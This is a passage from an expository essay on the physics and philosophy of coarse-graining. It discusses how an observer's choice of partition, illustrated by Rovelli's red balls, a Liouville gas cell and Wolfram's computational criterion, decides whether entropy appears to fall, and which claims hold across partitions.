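The observers report different drops in entropy, and each is right about the macrostates their own sensors create. Their target-size scores don't conflict, because the heat alarm gives only a range, which contains the exact score. If they combine their readings, they act as a single observer with a finer partition.

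Hemmo and Shenker's account therefore supports independence in the sense that physical facts about an observer fix the partition. *The layers that build up the notion of time* (2021) similarly argues that the choice of macroscopic variables is not arbitrary, because the available physical interactions with a system dictate it. Neither account determines which observer we should use. In the example, we could use the cooling unit's own thermostat as the observer, which is a physical part of the optimizer.

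Gömöri and colleagues also consider when different observers agree. Two instruments share a set of macrostates if they always agree with each other and at least one of them tracks the system. Mercury and alcohol thermometers, for instance, agree because both respond to the temperature of the gas. Agreement alone isn't enough, because two dials connected to each other could always show the same reading without responding to the gas.

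The strict definition is also sensitive to rare instrument errors. If the heat alarm occasionally fails to ring when the store is hot, silence is compatible with all three conditions, and the links join everything into a single cell. This happens even if the alarm works 99.9% of the time. Gömöri and colleagues suggest a weaker definition for noisy instruments that uses statistical inference, but then someone has to decide how reliable the inference must be.

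### Partitions that make anything converge

If any partition is allowed, almost any process can look like optimization on the entropy-drop measure. Suppose 100 gas molecules start in the left half of an isolated box and spread out to fill it. On the usual partition, which records how many molecules are on each side, entropy rises. But by Liouville's theorem, the set of final microstates has the same volume as the starting set, about 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the available phase space. We can put these final microstates in one cell and everything else in another. Almost all the starting microstates are then in the large cell and all the final ones are in the small cell, so the measured entropy falls by about 100 bits.

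*Is Time's Arrow Perspectival?* (Rovelli, 2015) gives another way to choose a coarse-graining under which entropy falls. Suppose 100 distinguishable balls move around a box at random, and at the end we paint every ball on the left red, about 50 of them. An observer who records only how many of these red balls are on the left would have counted about 25 at the start and counts all 50 at the end. The entropy of their arrangement falls from about 47 bits to zero. If we instead paint the balls that were on one side at the start, entropy rises.

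Rovelli uses this example to suggest that entropy may have been low in the past because of how we interact with the universe, not because the universe began in a special microstate. Rovelli's earlier paper, *Why do we remember the past and not the future?* (2014), conjectures that any typical motion of a sufficiently rich system obeys the second law, in either direction of time, for some choice of variables.

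Several requirements might exclude these partitions, but most of them catch only one of the two.

| Requirement | Cell of final gas microstates | Red balls |
|---|---|---|
| Someone chose the partition before the process ran | Passes | Fails |
| Finding the cell takes a simpler computation than the system's evolution | Fails | Passes |
| The partition has a short description | Passes | Fails |
| The partition is Markovian | Fails | Passes |
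| An ordinary instrument can detect the cells | Fails | Fails |

Choosing the partition in advance is a sound rule of evidence. There are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to choose which balls to paint, so some choice is bound to make the balls appear to converge. If we choose 50 balls beforehand, the chance that they all end up on the left is one in 2⁵⁰. But the rule doesn't exclude the cell of final gas microstates, because we can define that cell in advance from the law of motion.

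The requirement about computation comes from Stephen Wolfram's *My explanation of the Second Law*, which says coarse-graining must be "a computation that is less sophisticated" than the system's actual evolution. To check whether a gas microstate is in the special cell, we would have to run the molecules' motion backwards and see whether they all return to the left half. That takes about as much computation as the motion itself, so the partition fails the requirement. The red-ball partition meets it, because checking a list of balls is easy compared with calculating their collisions.

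Wolfram's requirement is principled because it limits which measurements observers can reasonably make without specifying which processes should count as convergent. But it depends on observers' abilities, so at most it gives a partition that observers with similar limits can agree on. The note also gives no way to compare the sophistication of two computations. For simple systems, the requirement may exclude too little. In the card example, checking whether a position is even or odd is simpler than calculating the shuffle, so the even-odd partition passes, although entropy falls by one bit under it.

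An observer can sometimes rely on the system's own dynamics instead of doing the computation. In a spin echo, for example, an experimenter can detect the hidden order without calculating the motion of each nucleus.

Requiring a short description excludes the red balls, because the observer needs a list of which ones are red. This is a reasonable way to penalize tailoring, but it depends on the reference computer. The Markovian requirement excludes the special gas cell, because the gas moves out of it. This is also reasonable if we want to predict the next cell from the current one, but it depends on the time step and the tolerance for error. The red balls meet the Markovian requirement because painting them doesn't change how they move. Their count behaves like that of any other 50 balls, and only the particular run is unusual.

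The requirement for an instrument is weaker than the table suggests, because someone might build an unusual one. Rovelli imagines adding a small, light ball for every possible set of large balls, attracted only to the balls in that set. One of these small balls would respond to exactly the red balls. David Albert objected that nature has only a few fundamental interactions. Rovelli replies that these interactions still allow very selective observers, since a radio can tune to a single band and human eyes respond to only three of the many variables that describe light. A radio selects waves by frequency, a physical property they share, but identical gas molecules have no property that would let an instrument respond to an arbitrarily chosen set of them.

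Rovelli also rejects the idea that our usual variables are the natural ones, because "natural" often means familiar, as when writing from left to right seems natural to some people. *Where was past low-entropy?* (2018) argues that creatures like us are products of entropy gradients. If so, it is unsurprising that we interact with the world through variables that show such a gradient. That could explain why observers with memories share certain variables, but it would not make those variables a feature of the system alone.

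### Claims that hold on many partitions

We can look for claims that hold for a whole class of partitions instead of looking for a single correct one. *Observers, Symmetries, and the Hierarchy of Language Classes* (2026) proves that an observer who records how many events of each type occurred, but not their order, cannot distinguish a history from a rearrangement of the same events, and neither can any coarser observer. For example, if the target is to put on socks before shoes, none of these observers can tell whether someone has reached it.

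The bounds on the target-size measure also hold across a class of partitions. If one observer establishes that a process scored at least 10 bits, any observer with a finer partition will also find that it scored at least 10 bits, because refining a partition never lowers the lower bound. The observers must agree on the target and the reference distribution.

The entropy-drop measure has no such guarantee in general, but it does if all N microstates are equally likely at the start. The initial entropy is then log₂ N on every partition. Refining a partition never raises the final entropy, so

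fall on a coarser partition ≤ fall on a finer one ≤ fall on the finest

In the cold store, the heat alarm shows a fall of 0.58 bits, so every finer partition must show at least that much. Tailoring the cells can't create a false fall when all microstates start out equally likely. If the system is also isolated and reversible, they remain equally likely and every partition shows no change. The 100-bit fall in the gas example was possible only because all the molecules started on the left. An experimenter who can randomize the starting state can get a lower limit on the fall without having the right partition, but this doesn't work for a process that nobody can restart.

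When a result depends on the partition, we can state the partition beside the number. *Macroscopicity and observational deficit in states, operations, and correlations* (2025) does this by defining observational entropy "with respect to" a particular measurement and including the measurement's name in the symbol. It also notes that the definition uses a uniform prior. For the cold store, we could report that the cooling unit lowered the entropy by 0.58 bits with respect to the heat alarm, starting from three equally likely conditions. Everyone can agree on that statement, including the owner of the frost alarm.

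Stating the partition lets readers see how someone obtained the result, and sometimes how much tailoring it required. For example, anyone who reports that the red balls lost 47 bits of entropy must also specify which 50 of the 100 balls are red, and that takes about 96 bits. But stating the partition doesn't make it a good one, since the claim that the gas lost about 100 bits with respect to the cell of its final microstates is equally true.
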